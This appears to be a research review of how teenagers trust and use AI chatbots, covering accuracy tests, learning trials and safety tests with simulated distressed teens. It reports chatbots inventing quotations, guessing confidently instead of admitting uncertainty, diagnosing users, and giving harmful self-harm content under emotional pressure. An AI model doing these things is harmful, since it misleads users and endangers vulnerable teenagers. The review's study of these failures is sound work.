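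Tanya Notley, who led the study, said that many young people understand how a search engine or a social media algorithm works but don't report taking steps to verify what they read. If the same is true of chatbots, lessons on how language models work won't be enough to make pupils check what chatbots tell them. Part of the funding came from ABC Education, which belongs to Australia's public broadcaster and has an interest in promoting teaching about news. Like Google's, most of the study's questions are about online information in general.

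American teenagers use AI for schoolwork nearly as often to get direct answers as to brainstorm or check their work, according to Common Sense Media (2026). NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,017 people aged 13 to 17 for the study in April and May. A bad idea from brainstorming does little harm, because pupils still have to develop it and may notice that it doesn't work, whereas they can simply copy down a direct answer.

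### Editing an answer without checking it

A Russian report has more specific figures on what teenagers do after they get an answer. The Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, prepared it with the mobile operator MTS and an alliance for protecting children online. CNews covered the findings on 1 December in *Доверяют и не проверяют* ("They trust and don't check", 2026).

The most common response, at 32 per cent, was to analyse and rework the material. Another 22.5 per cent used some of the AI's wording and facts. Only 13.7 per cent said their first step was to check the information independently. The researchers point out that a teenager can improve an answer's structure and style without correcting its factual errors.

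The teenagers' reasons for using AI help explain this, since checking uses up some of the time that AI saves. Some 63 per cent mentioned saving time and making the task easier, while 37 per cent wanted to understand the subject better.

These are the teenagers' own accounts, and the question about first steps probably makes checking look rarer than it is. A boy who rewrites a history essay and then looks up the dates would count as reworking it. So 13.7 per cent is closer to a minimum for the share who ever check. It is also compatible with Google's 77 per cent, because someone can often wonder about an answer but seldom look it up.

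A controlled experiment could directly measure whether pupils can tell correct chatbot answers from wrong ones. Researchers would give some pupils correct answers and others answers with planted mistakes, then count how many in each group accepted them. If pupils accepted 90 per cent of the correct answers and 85 per cent of the wrong ones, they would be trusting the chatbot almost blindly. If they accepted 90 per cent and 30 per cent, they would be good at spotting mistakes. A survey might not distinguish these two cases, because pupils in both might say they trust AI.

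Research on automated systems suggests that many people would accept an AI's mistakes. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports on tests of language models by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. In describing the risks, the institute noted that people tend to follow incorrect automated advice because they overlook signs of error or believe the system's judgement is better than their own. The second reason may apply particularly to teenagers, who mostly ask about things they haven't learned yet.

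### How often the answers are wrong

The BBC and the EBU ran the largest test with a Czech participant. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences, and most broadcasters translated them into their own languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sources and context, and for whether they presented opinion as fact or added opinions the sources didn't contain.

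The best-known result is that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem, though not all of these answers were false. Poor sourcing, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim, was the most common problem and affected 31 per cent of answers. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20 per cent, ranging from 18 to 22 per cent across the four chatbots. The accuracy figure is more relevant to a teenager who wants to know whether an answer is right.

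Even that may not match what teenagers would see, because the testers asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few 15-year-olds would do. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for their audience and used the results to call on regulators to act, so they had an interest in the outcome, as Google did in its survey.

Czech Radio took part, but the report gives no separate Czech error rate. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8 per cent at one broadcaster to 40 per cent at another. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, so a Czech figure of, for example, 20 per cent would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Some journalists may also have marked more strictly than others. In one Czech example, Perplexity answered that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither bans it nor expressly allows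 it.

Answers in English were more likely to include at least one link to a source. Some Czech pupils told the Brno researchers that they switch to English, which may make the answers easier for them to check.

The chatbots in this test are now out of date. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. By January 2026, Google had moved its AI search features to Gemini 3, according to its evidence to the British Parliament. The BBC's own results already showed signs of improvement in 2025. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, but with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop could be due to chance.

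In 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the test regularly. In July 2026 the EBU called for rules on AI and news, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results.

Forum AI tested newer models by putting more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other topics to four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). About 30 per cent of the answers contained at least one factual error. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* puts the rate at 9 per cent for ChatGPT, 25 for Gemini, 41 for Claude and 43 for Grok. On these figures, a teenager's choice of chatbot could matter as much as whether they check its answers.

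NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses a harsher method, counting how often chatbots repeat false claims that are already spreading online. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28 per cent in January. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, from Hacks/Hackers, reports that even the best models were wrong about one time in three on FACTS, Google's test of factual accuracy.

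| Test | When | Material | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU | May–June 2025 | 30 audience questions about the news | Significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| NewsGuard | Published September 2025 | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Over 3,100 questions about the news | At least one factual error | About 30% |
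| Google's FACTS, via Hacks/Hackers | Not established | Four kinds of factual task | Wrong answer | About 33% for the best models |

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact was less critical of chatbots' answers to more everyday questions. It asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then assessed their answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as asylum support. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and that none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. Their recurring faults were presenting old information as current and presenting rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

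### Why the error rate depends on the question

The BBC and the EBU put different questions to the same chatbots in the same weeks and found that the share of answers with a significant fault varied widely by question. Excluding problems with sources, the share was 9 per cent for how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, 14 per cent for where Elon Musk comes from, 47 per cent for how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake and 48 per cent for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

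The easier questions had short, settled answers. The death toll in Myanmar had changed daily, so the web contained many outdated figures. The question about a trade war required giving a lot of detail and carefully separating fact from opinion.

Most homework is more like the World Cup question. The facts about photosynthesis, for example, rarely change, and thousands of textbooks and websites explain them in much the same way. Error rates from news tests therefore probably overstate how often a chatbot misleads a pupil about biology. They are a better guide to how often it misleads a pupil about an election, a war or a new law.

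The length of an answer matters too. If each statement in an answer has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and mistakes occur independently, the chance of at least one mistake in an answer with n statements is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each statement has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, an answer with 15 statements has a 26 per cent chance of containing an error. A chatbot can therefore get almost every statement right and still do badly in a test such as Forum AI's, which counts every answer that contains an error. Shorter answers may lack context, however. Copilot's rate of significant problems with context was 23 per cent, about twice that of the other chatbots, and Swedish television's reviewers thought this was probably because its answers were the shortest.

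NewsGuard's 28 per cent rate applies to questions about hoaxes, and most of a teenager's questions have nothing to do with hoaxes. The rate still matters, because a teenager who has just seen a strange video may ask a chatbot whether it is real. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several models gave misinformation. Some did so even after Full Fact had published an article online with the correct answer.

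### Why mistakes are hard to notice

Some errors are easy to spot, as when Copilot named Francis as the current pope in May 2025 and gave the date of his death in the same reply. Most errors come with no such clue. When Finnish testers asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that none had been and that the testers might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. A 14-year-old who half remembered the story could easily have believed the chatbot over their own memory.

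Training is one reason for this confidence. OpenAI researchers cited in the BBC and EBU report argue that common ways of training and testing language models reward guessing. A pupil should always write something in a school test that gives no marks for a blank and takes none away for a wrong answer, and a model trained under similar scoring learns to do the same.

Chatbots have also almost stopped declining to answer. In NewsGuard's tests, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later, while the share of false claims they repeated rose from 18 to 35 per cent (NewsGuard, 2025). If all the remaining replies were correct, the share of correct replies also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent. But wrong answers replaced some of the refusals that had given teenagers a reason to look elsewhere.

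Links and quotation marks can make a wrong answer look checked. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer included three quotations with references to BBC articles. Two were invented and the third was altered. To discover this, a pupil would have had to open the articles and search for the quotations.

A chatbot may also accept a mistake in the question. ChatGPT gave confident advice when the consumer organisation Which? asked it how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* points out that the allowance is £20,000. Teenagers are especially exposed to this because someone learning a subject is more likely to start from a wrong assumption and less likely to realise it.

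### When it is reasonable to trust the answer

Nobody can check everything, and a teenager who looked up every answer might as well not use a chatbot. A check is worth making when

p × h > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, h is the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that a check takes two minutes and always reveals a mistake. If one answer in fifty is wrong, checking pays off only when a mistake would cost more than 100 minutes of trouble. If one in five is wrong, the threshold falls to ten minutes.

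By this standard, accepting an explanation of photosynthesis without checking it is usually sensible, especially since a teacher is likely to correct a mistake later. A dose of medicine would be worth checking even if only one answer in a thousand were wrong, because reading the leaflet takes two minutes and a mistake could put someone in hospital. The Czech 13-year-old who would ask AI about a runny nose but take anything more worrying to his parents was roughly following this rule.

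High trust among teenagers is therefore not alarming in itself, but it would be dangerous if they trusted AI "without reservation", accepting an answer about medicine as readily as one about photosynthesis. Neither the British nor the Russian figures suggest that most teenagers do this, but the Russian ones in particular suggest that many don't routinely check what AI tells them.

Experience may not teach teenagers to check what AI tells them. A pupil who asks a chatbot 20 questions a week will get 800 answers in a 40-week school year. If one in fifty is wrong, that makes 16 mistakes. If she checks one answer in ten, chosen at random, she will probably find one or two of the mistakes and conclude, correctly, that the chatbot is almost always right, but she will also have believed about 14 wrong answers.

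## Studies of the effects on learning and wellbeing

Chatbots can affect teenagers' learning and wellbeing, besides occasionally giving them wrong answers that they believe. A girl who gets her chemistry homework right with a chatbot's help may learn more or less chemistry than she would have without it. A boy who writes to one every night may become lonelier, or he may calm down and get some sleep. Surveys of how teenagers use AI can't settle either question, however many pupils they include.

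### What surveys taken at one moment cannot show

Prague pupils who repeatedly turned to AI first in hard times were twice as likely as other pupils to have very low wellbeing. Chatbots may have made them unhappy, perhaps by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Unhappy pupils may also be more likely to turn to chatbots, or something else, such as bullying, may lead to both.

A gap like this can appear even if chatbots have no effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pupils are lonely, and 30 per cent of the lonely pupils confide in a chatbot, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Then 120 pupils confide in one, and 30 of them (25 per cent) are lonely. Of the 880 who don't, 70 (8 per cent) are lonely. A survey would correctly find loneliness about three times as common among pupils who confide in AI, and many readers would conclude that AI caused the difference.

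If researchers measure the same pupils' loneliness and AI use in September and again in June, they can see whether heavy users became lonelier than classmates who were equally lonely in September. They can also see whether lonely pupils went on to use AI more. Prague's annual survey could allow these comparisons only if it linked each pupil's answers from one year to the next. Even then, something else that happens between surveys, such as a parents' divorce, might increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

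In a controlled experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the chatbot. With enough people, the groups will start with similar marks, friendships and family troubles, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the chatbot. But experiments are usually short, and participants do what researchers ask, which may not be what they would do at home.

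### The Turkish mathematics trial

An experiment at a large Turkish upper secondary school in autumn 2023 found that a chatbot could raise pupils' marks while reducing what they learned. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe the trial in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the journal PNAS published in its final version in 2025.

Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a teacher began each session by going over a topic and solving examples on the board. Pupils then worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam in which each problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

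Only the practice period differed between groups. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions:

- Pupils in the control group had their textbook and notes, but no computer.
- The "GPT Base" group had laptops with a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its instructions were to help with the current problem and do as the pupil asked.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had the same model with much longer instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, and the chatbot had to ask for the pupil's own work, give small hints and never reveal the full solution.

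The table gives average scores out of 100. Each chatbot group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, which is about five marks out of 100, with a margin of error of about four marks. This drop equals 0.2 standard deviations, a unit that researchers use to compare tests with different scales. One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a pupil's score and the average.

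The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than pupils who had only a textbook. Its safeguards prevented most of the harm.

To find out what went wrong with GPT Base, Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It was right only 51 per cent of the time. Pupils mostly just asked it for the answer. Its arithmetic mistakes lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning mistakes, although pupils should find arithmetic mistakes easier to spot, so many were probably copying answers without reading the working. This is useful evidence on trust because it is based on pupils' behaviour rather than their survey answers.

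The chatbot's mistakes in reasoning had no clear effect on how pupils did on the matching exam problems, so the lower exam scores probably came from skipping the work, not from learning wrong methods. Pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

The trial covered teenagers of upper secondary age, and GPT Base was much like the general chatbots that Czech pupils use. The school was less typical, since three-quarters of the pupils had two parents with degrees and more than 60 per cent had a private tutor. The exam came straight after practice, so the results don't show what pupils remembered a month later. The control group had no laptops, so distraction could explain part of the loss, though pupils with GPT Tutor also had laptops and did about as well as the control group.

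GPT-4 is old, and current models would get nearly all of these problems right. That would raise practice scores, but it might not help in the exam if the problem is that students copy the answers. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines results from many studies, found no significant difference in effect between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. It covers university students and both models are outdated, so it is weak evidence about today's chatbots.

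### What newer trials found

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the research in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published on 10 November 2026. "K-12" is the American term for schooling up to about age 18. Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, only 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect, and 42 of those were about tools for students. Most of the new studies involved students beyond school age.

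Students generally learned more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an article for the American newspaper Education Week, Schwartz (2026) also stressed that almost all the uses had caveats.

The table shows some of the review's trials with school pupils.

| Pupils | What they used | Comparison | Result |
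|---|---|---|---|
| England, 344 aged 14–15 | GPT-3.5 chatbot, to study two texts | Taking notes | Understood and remembered less |
| United States, 6,997 in grades 6–8 | AI tutor on a maths practice site | Same site without the tutor | No overall difference on a later test |
| Sierra Leone, 1,423 in grades 7–8 | Google's Gemini in half of maths lessons for eight weeks | Usual lessons | 0.26 standard deviations higher |
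| Taiwan, 90 in grade 10 | ChatGPT's study mode, which asks guiding questions | Feedback from classmates, or nothing | Better argumentation and critical thinking |
| Germany, 391 in grades 10–11 | GPT-4 feedback on English essays | Teachers' feedback | No significant difference in writing |
| Germany, 241 in grades 7–9 | GPT-4o with added study prompts | Standard ChatGPT | No significant difference in knowledge |

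The gain in Sierra Leone is a little larger than the loss in Türkiye. Google's own researchers took part in the Sierra Leone trial. Teachers set the objectives, pupils worked in pairs and the class discussed the results, which is very different from a teenager using a chatbot alone. Stronger pupils also gained more than weaker ones. The German trials took place in schools more like Czech ones, but neither compared AI with no help at all.

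In the English trial, pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, although they learned least when they used it alone. Like the Turkish pupils, they were poor judges of their own learning. A survey that asks Czech teenagers whether AI helps them learn could therefore get misleadingly positive answers.

The clearest sign of harm outside experiments comes from an American maths practice site. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 paper described by the education think tank FutureEd, uses 3.2 million records to compare text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that rely on graphs. According to Walker and colleagues, older students began spending less time on the text problems after ChatGPT came out, but only when unsupervised.

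On supervised tests, their odds of answering the text problems correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) fell by about 25 per cent relative to the graph problems. A student who used to get 70 per cent right would now get about 64 per cent. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use ChatGPT, so other causes are possible, but a general decline in effort or ability would have affected both kinds of problem.

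Some losses in learning may reflect less time spent studying. In a Brazilian trial, 85 business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it spent 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 for the others, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users may have learned as much per hour as the others, so whether they were worse off overall depends on how they used the time they saved.

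Experiments with university students also complicate the idea that chatbots should give hints rather than answers. In one American trial with GPT-5, students who immediately got the answer and an explanation scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. In another, 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI knew more both immediately afterwards and a week later. The gains seemed to last better among students who used it mainly for explanations than among those who used it mainly to draft, but the students chose how to use it, so this difference is only a correlation.

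In January 2026 the economist David Deming could find only a few good studies of AI's effects on learning, and they showed that AI without guidelines or safeguards did harm. By November, Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, had read more than 75 and saw "some cause for optimism". Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that one researcher found an AI tutor may have helped struggling American pupils aged about 11 to 14 with maths, but an AI assistant made university students less engaged and lowered their grades.

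Judging by these trials, what Czech pupils use AI for matters more than how often they use it. A figure for "regular use" doesn't distinguish a pupil who asks a chatbot to explain a proof from one who hands in an essay it wrote.

### Lower science scores among pupils who use AI

The largest body of data on AI and schoolwork comes from the 2025 PISA tests, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The tests covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. Students who didn't use AI to draft writing assignments did better than those who did (OECD, 2026).

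The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that pupils who never or almost never used AI for drafting averaged 509 points in science, while those who used it every day or almost every day averaged 481. The OECD treats a 28-point fall in reading as about a year and a half of learning. If science is similar, the gap between these two groups is about the same.

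The gap doesn't show that AI caused the lower scores. A pupil who finds writing hard has more reason to let a chatbot draft an essay, and would probably have scored below average in science anyway. PISA tests each pupil only once, so researchers can't compare the same pupils' scores before and after they started using AI.

Other results in the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA report, are hard to explain by harm from AI alone. Pupils who used AI about once a week "to help me learn" scored much the same as non-users from similar backgrounds, while both daily and occasional users scored lower. If AI use itself lowered scores, pupils who used it once a month should have scored higher than those who used it every week. The same problem arises with using AI to summarise texts and research new topics, where non-users scored highest but moderate users scored higher than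 rare ones.

Family background doesn't explain non-users' higher scores either. Frequent users tend to come from better-off families, whose children usually score higher, and non-users from poorer ones. Comparisons between countries don't help much, because students in some of the highest-scoring school systems use AI for schoolwork considerably more than students in others.

The OECD also found that frequent users did slightly better if their lessons included judging the quality of information from AI. About six in ten pupils had such lessons, and better-off pupils were more likely to have had them. After the OECD allowed for the background of pupils and schools, the lessons were no longer linked to higher science scores on average.

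These results cover general chatbots and pupils of the right age, and Czechia belongs to the OECD, so they apply to Czech teenagers better than most of the trials do. However, they are weaker evidence about cause and effect. The Turkish trial makes it plausible that AI accounts for some of the 28 points, but it doesn't show how many.

### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

One of the larger experiments on wellbeing comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The experiment used GPT-4o, which is also an old model now.

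The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, to speak with a version that had a neutral voice, or to speak with one that was more expressive and emotionally engaging. They also assigned the topic. Some people could discuss anything, some got a daily prompt on a personal subject, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how history had shaped technology. The three ways of talking and three kinds of topic made nine groups.

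Questionnaires measured loneliness from 1 to 4 and socialising with people from 0 to 5. Two more measured emotional dependence (distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences). The table shows the estimated differences at the end of the study, adjusted for participants' starting scores, with negative numbers indicating better results.

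| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

All the differences between assigned groups are small. On the loneliness scale, people differed from the average by about 0.77 points at the start, so a difference of 0.03 would be hard to notice. Discussing personal topics comes closest to confiding in the chatbot, and people who did so were very slightly lonelier but less dependent on it.

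The last row of the table attracted more worry, because people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to talk, so it remains unclear whether longer use caused these outcomes. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more without one causing the other.

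Time also complicates the comparisons between voice and text. The researchers adjusted for minutes of use per day, but the voices themselves led people to talk longer. People averaged 6.2 minutes with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares average voice users with unusually keen text users. This partly undoes the random assignment and makes the apparent advantage of voice less certain.

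Across all the groups, loneliness fell by 0.02 and so did socialising. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both changes. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can compare ways of using ChatGPT but can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. This is also only a correlation, but it is a reason to ask the same teenagers about trust and confiding, both covered in the October survey, and to publish how their answers overlap.

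The results don't apply well to Czech teenagers. The participants' average age was 40, more than a third were married and about half worked full time. Most had never used a companion app, and they talked to the chatbot for about five minutes a day because the study required it. Their use was different from that of a 15-year-old who writes to ChatGPT for an hour after a row at home.

### Chatbots built to support wellbeing

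Two trials in the Stanford review tested products designed to make people feel better, and their results are more encouraging. The first lasted six weeks and involved 486 American undergraduates. Some received Flourish, an app with a coaching chatbot, questions about mood, and exercises, while the others had only the support normally available to them.

The app improved resilience and the feeling of belonging, and reduced loneliness. Some of this benefit may have come from getting a new app and expecting it to work, since the comparison group got nothing new. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress, which matters for Prague because many girls there wanted help with these problems.

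The second trial had a better comparison group. For 14 days, 134 university students either discussed their social dilemmas with an AI companion or wrote about them in a journal without AI. One version of the companion affirmed what students said, another asked empathetic questions and a third offered general support. All three made students more confident in dealing with other people than the journal did. The affirming companion raised positive feelings most, while the questioning one improved the widest range of social and emotional skills and reduced negative feelings most.

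A teenager would probably enjoy the affirming companion more, so a company that wants people to come back would have a reason to build it. But the companion that asked questions seems to have done more good. Two weeks is too short to tell whether either leads people to spend more time with friends. The review gives the direction of the effects in both trials but not their size, so it isn't clear whether they would make much difference to a student's life.

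Neither trial included school pupils, and neither tested the effects of confiding in an ordinary chatbot. Flourish is also a wellbeing app for students in general, not a treatment for people with a diagnosed disorder. The trials give some support to the Czech government's aim of developing and checking digital tools for mental health, but much less to using ChatGPT for the same purpose.

Research on school pupils is less developed. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), the March edition of the Stanford review, described the effect of AI on students' emotional and social development as "largely unexamined" by studies of cause and effect. The number of studies with some social or emotional outcome rose from 3 to 11 by the November edition, but some of these measured things like motivation in class. Walker and colleagues still found little evidence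 on how routine use of AI for learning affects pupils' feelings and friendships.

Trials of this size can also miss rare but severe harm. If none of 981 people came to serious harm in a month, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or about 300 cases among 100,000 teenagers who confide in a chatbot. Averages can hide harm to a few users. A chatbot that slightly cheers up most users but badly misleads one in a thousand would look beneficial in every trial described here.

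## Test conversations and reported cases of harm

Researchers can pose as a distressed teenager and grade a chatbot's replies, which lets them look for dangerous ones without putting a child at risk. These test conversations can reveal failures that a trial with a few hundred participants would probably miss. But they can't show how many teenagers get dangerous replies, because researchers choose the conversations and usually pick difficult ones.

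### Companion apps and general chatbots

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion apps and 10 general chatbots and found that the companion apps did far worse. One researcher wrote to each chatbot as a teenager in each of three emergencies: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

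| Paediatricians' judgement | General chatbots | Companion apps |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 83% | 22% |
| Empathetic | 93% | 42% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed further care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific service | 73% | 11% |

The 83 per cent for the general chatbots is based on only 30 conversations, so its margin of error is about 13 points, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Surprisingly, the apps designed to act as friends were also rated less empathetic.

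Nine of the 15 companion apps were officially for adults only. But only five checked users' ages at all, and the researchers counted asking for a date of birth as a check. A Czech 14-year-old could probably have got into most of them.

### When a teenager refuses help or keeps asking

A much larger test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined how a teenager's behaviour affects chatbots' replies. The researchers ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots, based on 106 scenarios by American clinicians. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. For example, the teenager agreed to talk to a parent in one copy and refused in another.

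A second language model graded each conversation on up to 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot responded to signs of self-harm and whether it avoided making a diagnosis. The researchers ran the whole test twice, once without special instructions and once with a "teen-aware" instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from people and avoid emotional dependence.

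The overall failure rate was 43.3 per cent without the instruction and 24.9 per cent with it. Each scenario had about nine versions, and a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any of them, so these rates are not the share of conversations that went badly. A chatbot with an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each of nine versions would fail at least one of them 43 per cent of the time. The actual failure rate per version was higher than 6 per cent, and failures tended to occur together. In the conversations that compared accepting and declining help, the failure rate without the instruction was 20 to 24 per cent.

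The instruction helped with some problems and did nothing for others:

| Criterion | Failed without the instruction | Failed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

Even on emotional dependence, part of the improvement came from results moving from "fail" to "partly met". The share of fully adequate results rose only from about 4 to 18 per cent.

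Chatbots also often gave mental-health diagnoses when they should not have, failing that criterion 60 per cent of the time even with the instruction. A teenager who confides in a chatbot and believes whatever it tells them may come away convinced that they have a disorder.

Without the instruction, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager used emotional pressure to get around a refusal. When the teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the instruction and by 1.6 points with it.

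Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and Mock and colleagues examined this reasoning in nine such chatbots. When the reasoning mentioned the risk but lacked a full plan for dealing with it, 58 per cent of replies failed, hardly better than the 66 per cent when it missed the risk altogether. With a full plan, 14 per cent failed. When the reasoning included a decision to skip a step, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused. A clinician would be expected to return to the subject, although a considerate friend might also drop it.

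These results depend heavily on the automated grader. It agreed with clinicians reasonably well but far from perfectly, and for replies where a criterion applied, the comparison covered only 58 ratings. No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers sounded real. The researchers also accessed the models directly, without the instructions and filters that companies add to their apps, so a pupil using the ChatGPT app may get different replies.

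### Long conversations and newer models

Short tests can make a chatbot look safer than it is. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often replied appropriately to clear mental-health prompts in brief exchanges, but did much worse in longer conversations, where they strayed from the subject and missed hints that a teenager had given along the way. The test by Mock and colleagues was limited to twenty exchanges, while a real teenager might confide in a chatbot for months.

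Newer models have improved most at responding to plain statements, and according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, they respond much better than earlier versions when a simulated young person openly says they want to die. The review also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 44 per cent of replies to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm contained harmful content.

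A test by the research organisation Transluce, published in August 2026, supports the same conclusion, although it wasn't specifically about teenagers. InternetUA's *Провал захисту ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the test used more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. Chatbots almost never urged people to harm themselves, but most complied with some indirect requests related to suicide. A single reply could contain both a helpline number and harmful assistance.

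A newer model isn't always safer. When Mock and colleagues tested 18 chatbots without the teen-aware instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest failure rate, at 62.4 per cent, and did no better than the older Gemini 3.6 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest, at 14 per cent.

These tests provide little evidence about replies in Czech. Mock and colleagues call for future tests in several languages, and *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, an October 2026 study, used only English prompts. A Czech test would also need to check whether chatbots give Czech crisis lines, because an American one is of no use to a teenager in Ostrava.

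### How often teenagers meet harmful replies

The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that, in a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13 per cent said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones.

These figures are surprisingly high. Only a little over 60 per cent of the respondents used chatbots, so if 14.7 per cent is a share of everyone, about one user in four said a chatbot had encouraged them to self-harm. That is hard to reconcile with recent tests in which chatbots seldom encouraged self-harm. Some respondents may have used older chatbots or ones with weaker safeguards, or counted a dark joke from a chatbot playing a fictional character. Surveys also overstate rare experiences if a few teenagers tick shocking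 answers for fun, though this alone is unlikely to explain one answer in seven. The survey gives researchers good reason to ask Czech pupils the same question, though its figures are not a reliable estimate of how many teenagers have been harmed.

Younger teenagers may also be more easily misled. According to KPUG 1170, an American radio station, earlier Common Sense research found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice.

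### The lawsuits in the United States

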